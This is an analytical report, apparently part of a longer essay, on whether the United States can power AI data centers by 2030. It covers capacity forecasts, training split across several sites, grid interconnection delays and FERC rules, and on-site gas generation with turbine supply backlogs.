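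In a 2025 paper, EPRI and Epoch AI estimated American AI capacity at 5 GW and projected more than 50 GW by 2030, about half of a worldwide total above 100 GW. They based these projections on several growth estimates of 60% to 70% a year, drawn from chip production, company investment and industry forecasts. Their starting point soon looked too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports about 30 GW worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, three times what the paper assumed for that year. If half of that was in the United States, growth of 60% a year would bring American capacity to 98 GW by the end of 2029, close to the 100 GW of American AI demand in Epoch AI's later, aggressive case.

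EPRI's own forecast, *Powering Intelligence* (February 2026), covers all data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues counted operating, unfinished and announced projects state by state. They project 56 to 132 GW of nominal IT capacity in 2030, up from 35 to 44 GW in 2024. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, while the high scenario includes all projects in both groups and 30% of those in early planning.

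Nominal capacity tends to overstate load, because new data centers take several years to fill and usually peak well below their stated maximum. In the same scenarios, data centers use 380,000 to 790,000 GWh in 2030, which is an average draw of 43 to 90 GW, though peak demand would be higher.

SemiAnalysis has a far larger forecast. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes an American buildout going from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". These must be yearly additions rather than totals, because the country already had more than 21 GW of data centers in 2024 by EPRI's count. The article also expects annual sales of on-site power equipment for data centers to pass 50 GW by 2029. Growth from a total of 21 GW to 84 GW would average only about 16 GW a year, too little to support those sales.

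If the figures represent additions that grow at a steady rate, they total about 236 GW over the five years from 2026 to 2030. EPRI's high scenario adds roughly 90 to 100 GW over the six years from 2024.

Two other forecasts fall between these extremes. The consultancy McKinsey expects American data center demand to rise from 34 GW in 2025 to 81, 96 or 114 GW in 2030, depending on how quickly AI spreads and construction proceeds. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, compiled forecasts from utilities and grid planners. The total was 166 GW of additional peak demand by 2030, about 90 GW of it from data centers, according to Energy Central's *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers*. Industry estimates that discount speculative and double-counted projects put the data center part at 60 to 65 GW.

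| Forecast | What it counts | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | Capacity of US AI data centers | Over 50 GW |
| Epoch AI, aggressive case | US AI power demand | 100 GW |
| Blanford and colleagues | Nominal IT capacity of all US data centers | 56–132 GW |
| Blanford and colleagues | Average draw of the same data centers | 43–90 GW |
| McKinsey | Demand from all US data centers | 81–114 GW |
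| Grid Strategies | Data centers' addition to US peak demand | About 90 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | New US data centers in a single year | 84 GW |

Much of the spread comes from these definitions, but EPRI and SemiAnalysis also disagree about how much companies will build. EPRI counts projects developers had disclosed by early 2026 and assumes many will fail. It can miss later projects that could still open by 2030. SemiAnalysis builds its forecast from individual buildings and expected demand for chips. Its figure for 2030 would require the United States to add, in one year, nearly three times the AI capacity the whole world had at the end of 2025. Around 100 GW for all American data centers is a reasonable figure for testing the necessity claim, and frontier training would account for a good deal less than that.

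### Splitting one run across several sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) sets out a design for a 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of optical fiber.

The design uses data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model. At each step, the developer divides a large batch of training text among the sites according to their computing capacity. Each site computes how its share should change the model, and the sites then add these changes together over the network and apply the same update to every copy. They communicate once per step, so the method works if the exchange is quick compared with the computing.

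Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes about 1.8 million steps, so each step in a 100-day run can take 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows another 0.25 seconds per step for the exchange, about 5% of the computing time.

A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. The update contains 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and sending it over a link of 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds, for a total of just under 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take no more than 105 days, and in practice they could start sending part of an update before finishing the rest.

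No ordinary connection comes close to 6 petabits per second, but dedicated fiber along American highways is cheap at this scale. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fiber and $120 million for switches. Together that is less than half a percent of the cost of the buildings, which is about $90 billion, and the racks of chips cost another $150 billion. Extending the ring to Abu Dhabi would be much harder, because it would take the equivalent of 30 cables like MAREA, which runs under the Atlantic.

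The batch size is the least certain number in the design. Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller experiments, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used batches of at most 63 million tokens for its V3 model. If the largest useful batch were half as big as Epoch AI assumes, training would take twice as many steps, with half as long for each exchange, and the links would need about 12 petabits per second. At Epoch AI's prices, the network would cost around $560 million, still well under 1% of the cost of the buildings.

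The electricity supply in the design is less convincing. Epoch AI chose gas plants with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, about 10 GW altogether. The largest, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could over a year because it runs when demand on the local grid peaks. Grid planners count on it for those hours, so it could supply more energy over the year but may not have power to spare at the peak. A data center beside it would have to cut its demand at those times or bring its own supply. Epoch AI thinks these particular plants are unlikely to be available, and uses them to show that many places have a few hundred megawatts of power.

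### Why developers still want large campuses

Google has already split the training of a frontier model, Gemini 1.5, among data centers in separate metropolitan areas, though it has not disclosed the distances. EPRI cites reports that Google has linked training clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Microsoft plans a network of large AI sites that would train models across regions. None of these examples shows a multi-gigawatt run working over thousands of kilometers, but splitting training among sites is in commercial use.

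Volunteers who pool computers over the public internet have connections too slow for ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI also thinks they are unlikely to gather enough computing power for frontier training this decade.

Companies still prefer a single campus where they can get one. Splitting a training run across sites adds long network links that can fail during the run, and engineers have to save progress and schedule work across all the sites. The developer must also get permits and find skilled workers in many places, and secure a fiber route across state lines. A single campus can run any training method that works on scattered sites, as well as methods that need much faster communication.

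Power becomes harder to find as a campus grows. John Ketchum, then chief executive of the utility company NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 16 GW campus would need several of them or a great deal of its own generation. Crusoe, which builds data centers, nonetheless says its 1.8 GW site in Wyoming can expand to 10 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report several Texas projects of more than 5 GW with on-site power, but consider only a few of them credible.

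Epoch AI expects companies to secure the biggest sites they can and to split a training run across sites only when they have to. For runs above 10 GW, it expects them to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. A developer that cannot find 10 GW at one US site could therefore split the run across several US sites before resorting to going abroad, though this would make the training system more complicated.

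Training is also becoming easier to spread across sites. The design above assumes pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and every chip contributes to each update. Epoch AI chose pretraining as the hardest case. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that succeed. Separate sites can generate these attempts, as well as artificial training data, without exchanging a full update at every step. Epoch AI expects much of a future 10 GW cluster's computing to go to such work.

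Experiments are even easier to distribute across sites, because a company runs many of them and each can stay within one site. If training, experiments and inference continue to use equal shares of power, a developer with 12 GW would use about 4 GW for training and could spread part of that across sites too. Neither EPRI nor Epoch AI is confident about the future shares, and Epoch AI warns that a new training method that requires more communication could make a single large campus advantageous again.

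## Why a connection to the American grid takes years

Premise 2 of the necessity claim is that the American grid cannot connect enough power for AI data centers in time. No single body controls these connections. Utilities own most of the wires, and in much of the country a regional grid operator such as PJM coordinates them and runs the wholesale market. FERC regulates the operators' rules for interstate transmission. States regulate retail sales and decide where companies may build lines and power plants.

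### From request to power

A developer that wants 1 GW for a new campus in PJM's territory applies to the local utility, not to PJM. It tells the utility where the site is, how much power the site will need at its peak and how quickly demand will grow. According to FERC, utilities have their own study procedures, and PJM's tariff, its FERC-approved prices and terms, contains no study rules specific to large loads.

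The developer then pays for the studies. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if the site needs a simulation of very fast electrical disturbances. The local utility may ask for another $25,000. Together these charges can total $335,000, while a 1 GW campus costs roughly $24 billion at the prices in Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW training run. A developer that plans to build one campus can therefore easily afford to apply in several places.

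Next, the utility's engineers carry out the load study, simulating the network at peak demand with the campus added to find lines or transformers that would overload. A campus this large can add substantially to a local utility's peak demand. AES Ohio, a utility in PJM, expects 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak, so a 1 GW customer would equal almost a third of its present peak.

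When the simulation shows an overload, the engineers plan a network upgrade, such as a new line or a larger substation. PJM checks that the utility's local plan doesn't harm the wider grid. If growth in one area strains the regional network, PJM may have to plan larger projects too. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Virginia, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM, or $1.2 billion per gigawatt.

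Utilities often ask developers for financial guarantees before construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe large letters of credit, security deposits and contracts that require developers to pay for power even if they don't use it. The data center company Switch arranged a multi-billion-dollar letter-of-credit facility in 2026 to back such commitments.

The utility also has to order transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, and promised dates often slip at this stage. In a typical case, a utility offers 500 MW for 2027 and later tells the developer it cannot deliver until 2029 because the equipment is unavailable. Many utilities pay no penalty for being late.

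Finally, the utility and the developer test the connection and energize the site. SPP requires large customers to send it live data, let the local transmission operator disconnect them remotely, and limit changes in demand to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1 GW campus takes 50 minutes to reach full load. The split-second power swings of a training run would exceed that limit unless the developer smooths them on site.

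### The separate queue for power plants

New power plants go through their own studies. The median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress magazine's *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The grid operator first simulates the network at peak demand with the plant running and gives the developer an estimate of the upgrade costs. If the developer goes ahead, the operator designs the physical connection and gives a second estimate. The operator and developer then sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months.

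Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. Some never had a customer for the power, and some had asked to connect the same project in several places to find the cheapest. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo their studies of projects further back in the queue, because they had assumed the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. In an extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had started running. Long waits and unpredictable costs encourage developers to submit extra requests as insurance, which makes the queue longer.

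Grid operators have responded by studying projects in groups, so that one withdrawal matters less. FERC accepted PJM's version of this reform in November 2022, and PJM (2025) reports that it began the change in July 2023, once it had cleared enough of its backlog. The transitional rules cover requests dating back to April 2018.

Delays in connecting new power plants to the grid also delay the data centers those plants would supply, because a utility can promise firm power only if its region has enough accredited capacity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, found effectively no spare capacity nationally. Each new gigawatt of data center demand therefore needs another gigawatt of effective capacity in the same planning region.

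Data center requests can also delay power plants. Speculative requests distort demand forecasts, and investors who doubt the forecasts have less reason to build. Studying a plant and a data center separately can also create unnecessary work. A plant next to a data center may need few new lines, but engineers who study the plant alone must plan to carry its output to customers elsewhere.

### Waits by region

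Song and colleagues compare the time from planning a data center to connecting it in several large markets.

| Region | Operating data centers | Planned data centers | Time to connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 11.3 GW | 37.5 GW | 7 years |
| Atlanta | 1.8 GW | 10 GW | 5 years |
| Dallas | 1.8 GW | 10 GW | 2.5 years |

A project started in December 2026 would get power in late 2033 in Virginia, late 2031 in Atlanta and mid-2029 in Dallas. These are general figures, and a 1 GW campus could take longer than a small one. The Virginia figure may be closer to a maximum than an average, because CSIS describes waits in the north of the state as "up to 7 years".

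Atlanta and Dallas have the same amount of operating and planned capacity, so the volume of construction does not explain why the wait for power is twice as long in Atlanta. In Dallas, the wait is no longer than the 18 to 36 months it takes to build a data center, so a developer could apply for power, start building and lose little or no time waiting for a connection.

Texas connects power plants faster partly because of the "connect and manage" policy of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. The policy lets a plant start running before the utility finishes the network upgrades, as long as ERCOT may reduce its output when lines are full. Other operators offer a similar option, but a plant that takes it gives up the payments they make for firm capacity, so developers outside Texas choose the slower, firm connection for most projects. ERCOT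 makes no such payments, so Texas plants don't give them up by connecting early. CSIS also credits the state's lenient permitting and plentiful land.

This advantage may not last. By October 2025, developers had asked ERCOT to connect 143.5 GW of data centers, compared with a record peak demand of 85.9 GW, according to Works in Progress. Many of these projects will never be built, but ERCOT forecasts that it will be unable to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

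### Whether the country is short of generation

The waits have four main causes: slow studies, too little firm generation, too few transmission lines, and shortages of electrical equipment. Analysts disagree most about generation.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that the shortage is real. They tracked 40,000 American generating units and estimated when new ones would start running and how much accredited capacity each would provide. In their June 2026 model, the country adds barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year after retirements, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Headroom in the model is already close to zero and turns negative by 2027. They expect developers to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027. Solar and batteries will each add more than 20 GW a year, but a much smaller share of that capacity is accredited.

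By a rough calculation, the grid could be about 72 GW short by 2030. If annual additions rise steadily from 15 GW in 2026 to 20 GW in 2030, they total about 88 GW. At PJM's ratio of 0.926 GW of accredited capacity for each gigawatt of peak demand, they could serve about 94 GW of new demand. The utility forecasts that Grid Strategies compiled show peak demand growing by 166 GW over the same period, including 90 GW from data centers. If data centers added only the 60 to 65 GW that industry estimates support, the shortfall would be about 45 GW. Other regions' ratios will differ from PJM's, and the forecasts for customers other than data centers may also be too high.

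PJM's two recent capacity auctions support SemiAnalysis's view. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that both left PJM more than 6 GW below its target, and that the July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources even though forecast demand had risen by roughly 2 GW. High prices had not solved the problem, although the cost of PJM's capacity auction had already jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year.

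Crosier and colleagues offer one explanation for the weak response. A new plant lowers the price that all plants receive, including the owner's other plants. In their model, an investor can therefore make the most profit by no longer building plants while demand is still growing. PJM also caps its auction prices, and FERC agreed in April 2026 to extend the cap to the next two auctions.

The shortage had been developing for years, but few people noticed while demand was flat. CSIS reports that the rated capacity of American power plants grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. When it applied PJM's ratings to the whole country, it found that effective capacity had stayed flat or fallen, because wind and solar had replaced coal plants. CSIS calls this a rough adjustment, since each region rates its plants differently.

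Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and that the difficulty lies in connecting them and the power plants to serve them. Every American grid has more generating capacity waiting to connect than its peak demand. Much of the existing system also sits idle outside peak hours. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the time.

These figures are evidence of spare energy and willing investors, but not of spare firm power. A data center could use the idle capacity only by cutting its own demand when demand on the grid peaks. The projects in the queue have not been built yet, and most probably never will be.

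Works in Progress is more convincing about how the shortage arose. Many renewable projects have spent five years or more in PJM's queue, and Works in Progress reports that connecting just 30% of them would have cut the cost of the $14.7 billion auction by 63%. Faster interconnection studies in the early 2020s would therefore have left PJM with more capacity today.

Faster studies would do less to speed up connections now, because many projects have already cleared them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that projects totalling about 57 GW had cleared PJM's studies and had either signed connection agreements or received offers. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. The main reasons were permit refusals, supply delays and failure to secure financing, which faster studies would not have prevented.

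### Lines, transformers and breakers

Works in Progress cites a survey in which power plant developers named transmission construction as the leading cause of delay. When transmission lines are full, operators run expensive plants near customers instead of cheaper ones farther away. This and other grid inefficiencies cost Americans $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than in 2022.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider new long-distance lines too slow to build for the AI buildout and expect no major expansion before the 2030s. Utilities can get more capacity from existing lines sooner. FERC says technologies such as better conductors, devices that redirect power to less loaded lines, and line limits that adjust to the weather can often add capacity within one to three years. However, FERC found that PJM's tariff does not clearly require engineers to consider these options when they study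 a large load.

Even an applicant with an approved connection and enough generation nearby still needs electrical equipment. Song and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. SemiAnalysis puts the lead time for transformers that connect power plants to transmission lines at three to four years, up from about 18 months. These shortages can leave a finished data center without a connection, and they also delay the power plants that would supply it.

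### Permits for lines and plants

A transmission line usually needs permission from each state it crosses. State regulators decide whether the line is necessary and where it may run, and local governments may have their own requirements. If the route crosses federal land, the federal agency in charge must also assess its environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act. A 2023 amendment limits a short assessment to one year and a full environmental impact statement to two years, although agencies can extend both deadlines.

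Gas plants need an air permit, normally from a state agency, and many states also require approval of the site. For a major new source of pollution, the federal Clean Air Act gives the agency one year to decide after it receives a complete application. On-site plants need air permits too. For example, Crusoe applied to the Texas environmental agency to install up to 933 MW of gas generation at its Goodnight campus.

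The legal deadlines do not include the months or years a developer may spend preparing an application, changing a route or defending a permit in court. According to SemiAnalysis, permitting caused 29% of changes to power project milestones in PJM between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays caused 23%. Local opposition to data centers can also add delay.

### What FERC decided about large loads

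In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. His department proposed applying the rules to loads above 20 MW, standardizing procedures, and studying data centers together with power plants. PJM (2025) warned FERC that a uniform, centralized process would bring its own costs and delays and could undermine the goal of connecting customers faster.

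On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones within 60 days. Many observers had expected a national rule, according to the law firm Willkie's analysis, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). FERC explained that the operators' markets and regions differ too much for a single solution.

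The orders did not by themselves change any operator's tariff (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They apply only to the six operators, which do not include ERCOT. Atlanta gets no direct benefit because Georgia has no regional grid operator. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC will dictate solutions if the operators fail to act (quoted in Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

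FERC (2026) later gave PJM another 90 days, until November 16. On October 9, it rejected most of a separate PJM plan that would have let PJM cut power to new large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. The plan would have covered sites of at least 50 MW entering service after June 1, 2027, Power Magazine reports. The commission found that PJM was intruding on the states' authority and might be discriminating among customers, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

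On November 16, PJM submitted a new proposal to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). When a load and a plant are close together, a joint review could avoid upgrades that neither needs, but PJM cannot start these reviews until FERC approves the proposal.

### Rules already in force

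FERC has already accepted several narrower changes. Since June 2026, PJM has had an expedited track for large new power plants and expansions, with a study that takes roughly ten months. It can consider up to ten such requests a year (PJM, 2026). PJM also lets a new plant take over a closing plant's connection rights or use spare connection capacity at an existing plant.

SPP has gone further for data centers by letting large customers take power for up to seven years while they wait for firm service, provided SPP can interrupt the supply. It also has a faster study for power plants that serve a large load no more than two substations away. The neighboring operator MISO told FERC it would propose a similar fast track for plants that serve a data center on the same site and send no power to the wider grid, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

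PJM offers fewer options to data centers that aren't next to a power plant. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create interim and interruptible services for data centers that share a site with a generator, and it set many of the terms in June 2026. In the order that led to PJM's November proposal, FERC asked for similar services for flexible customers elsewhere on the grid.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on electricity customers of 75 MW or more, mainly protects the grid. If a data center wants to use a power plant that was operating before September 2025, ERCOT takes up to 120 days to study the effect on other customers. The state's Public Utility Commission can then refuse the arrangement or require the data center to reduce demand in emergencies. This review does not apply to a data center that builds a new plant.

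Under its new Batch Zero process, ERCOT studies large customers' connection requests together and limits how much power each site may draw from the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW data center with its own power plant might agree never to draw more than 100 MW. A site without a plant can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its demand when lines are overloaded, an arrangement that lasts until the utility builds enough capacity. Both options let a site use more power before the upgrades are finished, though ERCOT does not describe either as a faster connection.

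### Which changes can shorten waits before 2030

Conditional service can probably help soonest because it uses existing plants and lines, but data centers must cut their demand or run on their own power when the grid is short of electricity. Developers also still have to wait for a substation and transformers. SPP and ERCOT already offer conditional service, while PJM's version for most large loads depends on FERC.

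Faster studies will help new gas plants less this decade. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that developing one takes at least four years even under optimistic assumptions, mainly because of equipment. Even with PJM's ten-month study, a developer that started from scratch in mid-2026 could expect power in mid-2030 at the earliest. Faster studies could help solar and battery projects more, as well as gas developers that ordered turbines years ago.

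When a coal plant closes, a utility has to replace its firm power before it can promise any to a new data center. Delaying the closure postpones that need, though it adds no capacity. As recently as 2023, analysts expected 70 to 100 GW of coal capacity to close by 2035. CSIS thinks closures will now come later, which would leave more new generation for data centers before 2030.

The evidence supports premise 2 for firm power at the national scale. Faster studies and new long-distance lines are unlikely to close a gap of tens of gigawatts by 2030. The premise fails for an individual developer that can get a connection in Dallas in two and a half years or accept occasional interruptions. A developer can also leave the queue or generate its own power while it waits. When xAI's Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW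 of gas turbines on site.

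## Gas power built at the data center

xAI's on-site turbines in Memphis looked eccentric in 2024. By September 2026, manufacturers had firm orders for 75 GW of equipment to power AI computing from behind the meter, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter of 2026, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*. The equipment consists mainly of turbines, piston engines and fuel cells that run on natural gas. On-site gas is the most important test of premise 3, that nothing else in the United States can make up for a slow grid in time, because developers are already building it on a large scale.

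### The machines

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. A simple-cycle plant stops there. A combined-cycle plant also boils water with the exhaust and runs a steam turbine, which raises its efficiency above 60%. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that this is 50–80% better than a simple-cycle plant. Combined-cycle plants are therefore cheap to run, but their largest parts weigh 300 to 500 tons and construction takes about two years. Epoch AI puts the time from order to operation at 36 to 48 months, versus 18 to 24 months for smaller simple-cycle turbines. The smaller machines can cost over 50% more to build for the same output.

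Many of the smaller turbines are aeroderivatives, jet engines adapted for use on the ground. Others are industrial turbines, which run cooler and cost less to maintain. Piston engines work like car engines but are far larger, and they lose less output in hot weather than turbines. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Pandey and colleagues described these options in December 2025.

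| Machine | Output per unit | Cost per kW | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months for delivery, 2–4 weeks to install |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months for delivery |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months for delivery |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install |

The largest piston engines can take another ten months to install and test. Small ones are faster to install, but there are many more to maintain. A site with 500 engines that each need minor servicing every 2,000 hours would have to do about 42 services a week. Fuel cells are almost as efficient as a combined-cycle plant, but the owner has to replace the cells every five or six years.

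### Why 1 GW of firm power takes more than 1 GW of machines

A data center with a peak facility load of 1,000 MW and no grid connection could match that load with twenty 50 MW turbines, but it would have full power only when all twenty were running. If each turbine is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, all twenty are available only 36% of the time (0.95^20), so the site would have less than full power for almost two-thirds of the year.

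With spare turbines, the site has full power whenever at least twenty are working. The same calculation gives a very different result for 400 MW turbines, of which the site needs three.

| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Share of the year with full power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 MW | 1,000 MW | 36% |
| 22 × 50 MW | 1,100 MW | 91% |
| 25 × 50 MW | 1,250 MW | 99.88% |
| 26 × 50 MW | 1,300 MW | 99.98% |
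| 3 × 400 MW | 1,200 MW | 86% |
| 5 × 400 MW | 2,000 MW | 99.88% |

Five large turbines can provide the same reliability as 25 small ones, but they need 750 MW more total capacity because each failure removes 400 MW. The cost of this spare capacity can therefore offset much of the fuel savings from using large turbines. With 1,300 MW of small turbines, the site could match the US grid's average availability of 99.93%.

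Hot weather increases the number of turbines needed. If heat cut each small turbine's output to 45 MW, the site would need 23 running instead of 20, before counting spares. The calculation also assumes that turbines fail independently, but a break in the gas supply would stop them all at once.

In Shackelford County, Texas, the power company VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of engines for a data center with 1.4 GW of IT equipment. Cooling and other overhead account for most of the difference. Pandey and colleagues estimate that only 10–17% is reserve, less than in the example above. Some AI companies accept thinner reserves because an interrupted training run can resume from its last saved state. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centers are designed for only about 99% availability and have no backup generators. In the example, 24 small turbines, or 1,200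 MW, would meet that target.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an islanded site with 1 GW of IT equipment costs about $5 billion. They compare this with $100 billion a year in sales to users of AI models, which would cover the cost in less than three weeks. That revenue figure is very generous. At the prices in Carnegie's model of an American data center, 1 GW would earn about $24 billion a year, and the plant would cost about two and a half months of sales. At either revenue figure, a developer who would otherwise wait a year or more for grid power can afford the plant.

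### The queue for large turbines

Gas equipment can relieve the grid only if manufacturers can deliver it, and the three leading ones all have backlogs of several years. The output plans in the table come from Epoch AI, except the 30% increase for Mitsubishi, which Pandey and colleagues report. The backlog figures come from Jaffe (2026).

| Manufacturer | Planned output per year | Backlog in mid-2026 |
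|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW in 2026, 24 GW by 2028 | 116 GW |
| Siemens Energy | 22 GW in 2025–2027, over 30 GW by 2028 | 69 GW |
| Mitsubishi | An increase of 30% to 100% | 35 GW of large turbines |

GE Vernova would need almost six years to clear its 116 GW backlog at 20 GW a year. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company was already taking reservations for 2031 deliveries in July. Siemens Energy had sold out until its 2028 fiscal year, and S&P Global quotes an executive who said slots for 2029 and 2030 were going quickly. Epoch AI's figure of 18 to 48 months therefore applies to customers already in the queue. A customer who joined GE Vernova's queue today would probably not get a turbine before 2031.

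Production is still too low to meet the plans. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to 12 GW a year, and signed contracts for 20 GW. The company said it would reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter and was working toward 30 GW, according to Arkolith's *GE Vernova's 116 GW Backlog Tests AI Power Demand*.

Gas turbine manufacturers have reason to be careful about expanding. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, just before the market collapsed, and its annual output fell below 10 GW between 2017 and 2022. The planned 24 GW would only restore output to its level before 2017. Four Western companies make most of the turbine blades, from heat-resistant alloys that few factories can work. These blade makers are much smaller than the turbine manufacturers and would suffer more if they expanded for an AI boom that didn't last.

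The backlog overstates firm demand, however, because GE Vernova counts reservations as well as orders. Of the 21 GW it signed in the first quarter, 19 GW were reservations, according to Industrial Info Resources, a market research company. Customers turned 10 GW of reservations into orders in the second quarter (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). Holbrook and colleagues also found speculators who had paid deposits on turbines without having a data center to power. Some have sold their places in the queue at a profit. In one sale, the buyer paid 16% above the factory price, or 46% above it once all costs were included.

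New contracts appear to be slowing but remain very large. GE Vernova signed 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, but only about 11 GW of that came in the third quarter, roughly half the average pace of the previous two quarters. It still expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by year-end, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд на фоне роста продаж газовых* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Datacenter Dynamics. The company expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025.

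No manufacturer publishes the share of its turbines going to American data centers. Data center operators make up 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers, counted by number of buyers rather than gigawatts ordered. Epoch AI estimated that AI accounts for 65% of recent Siemens Energy orders, and that the United States provides about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's. If turbine shipments in 2028 matched those revenue shares, the two companies would send about 16 GW a year to the United States (40% of GE Vernova's 24 GW plus 20% of Siemens Energy's 30 GW). Utilities want many of those turbines too. If data centers got half, they would receive 8 GW a year, too little to close a grid shortfall of 45 to 72 GW by 2030.

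### Engines, fuel cells and the forecast for on-site power

Data center developers have alternatives to large turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in June 2026 that other equipment makers had made it far easier than many feared to get around the limits at GE Vernova and Siemens Energy. By September, 22 manufacturers had won off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts each, up from 12 a year earlier. Developers face less competition for piston engines because utilities buy few of them, and the engines need less of the specialized metal that limits turbine production.

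The makers of gas engines and fuel cells are also expanding faster. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the Austrian engine maker INNIO plans to expand from 3.5 GW to about 10 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. Bloom Energy, which makes nearly all the fuel cells that data centers have ordered, planned to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

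Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that on-site power will serve well over half of new American data centers from 2028. They estimate how much power data centers will demand, subtract what they expect the grid to supply, and assign most of the remainder to on-site power. The forecast therefore depends on their estimate of demand, which is very high. If companies build fewer data centers than they expect, the grid can serve a larger share of them.

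SemiAnalysis, which published this forecast, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its *Energy Model* to investors, power producers, hyperscalers, developers and utilities. Its figures come from a project-by-project list that only customers can inspect. But it reports obstacles and late projects in detail, which a promoter of the industry would have little reason to do.

At the Shackelford ratio, the 75 GW of equipment on firm order would power roughly 46 GW of computing. Holbrook and colleagues expected about 3 GW of American computing to run on on-site gas plants by the end of 2026, and forecast that this would at least double each year for several years. Doubling every year through 2030 would bring the total to 48 GW, while growth of 60% a year would bring it to about 20 GW.

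The grid shortfall of 45 to 72 GW includes cooling, so with a peak overhead of 40%, it corresponds to 32 to 51 GW of computing. On-site gas could close all or nearly all of that gap if the orders become working plants on schedule, but only about 40–60% of it at the slower rate. Either way, premise 3 is false if it treats the grid as the only source of American power.

### xAI in Memphis

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, shows how fast a developer can work with equipment that already exists. The company installed 100,000 GPUs in four months in 2024. Instead of ordering turbines and waiting, it rented 16 MW units, small enough to travel by truck, from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. VoltaGrid supplied another 34 truck-mounted gas engines. xAI later connected the site to the grid, so the generators served as a bridge.

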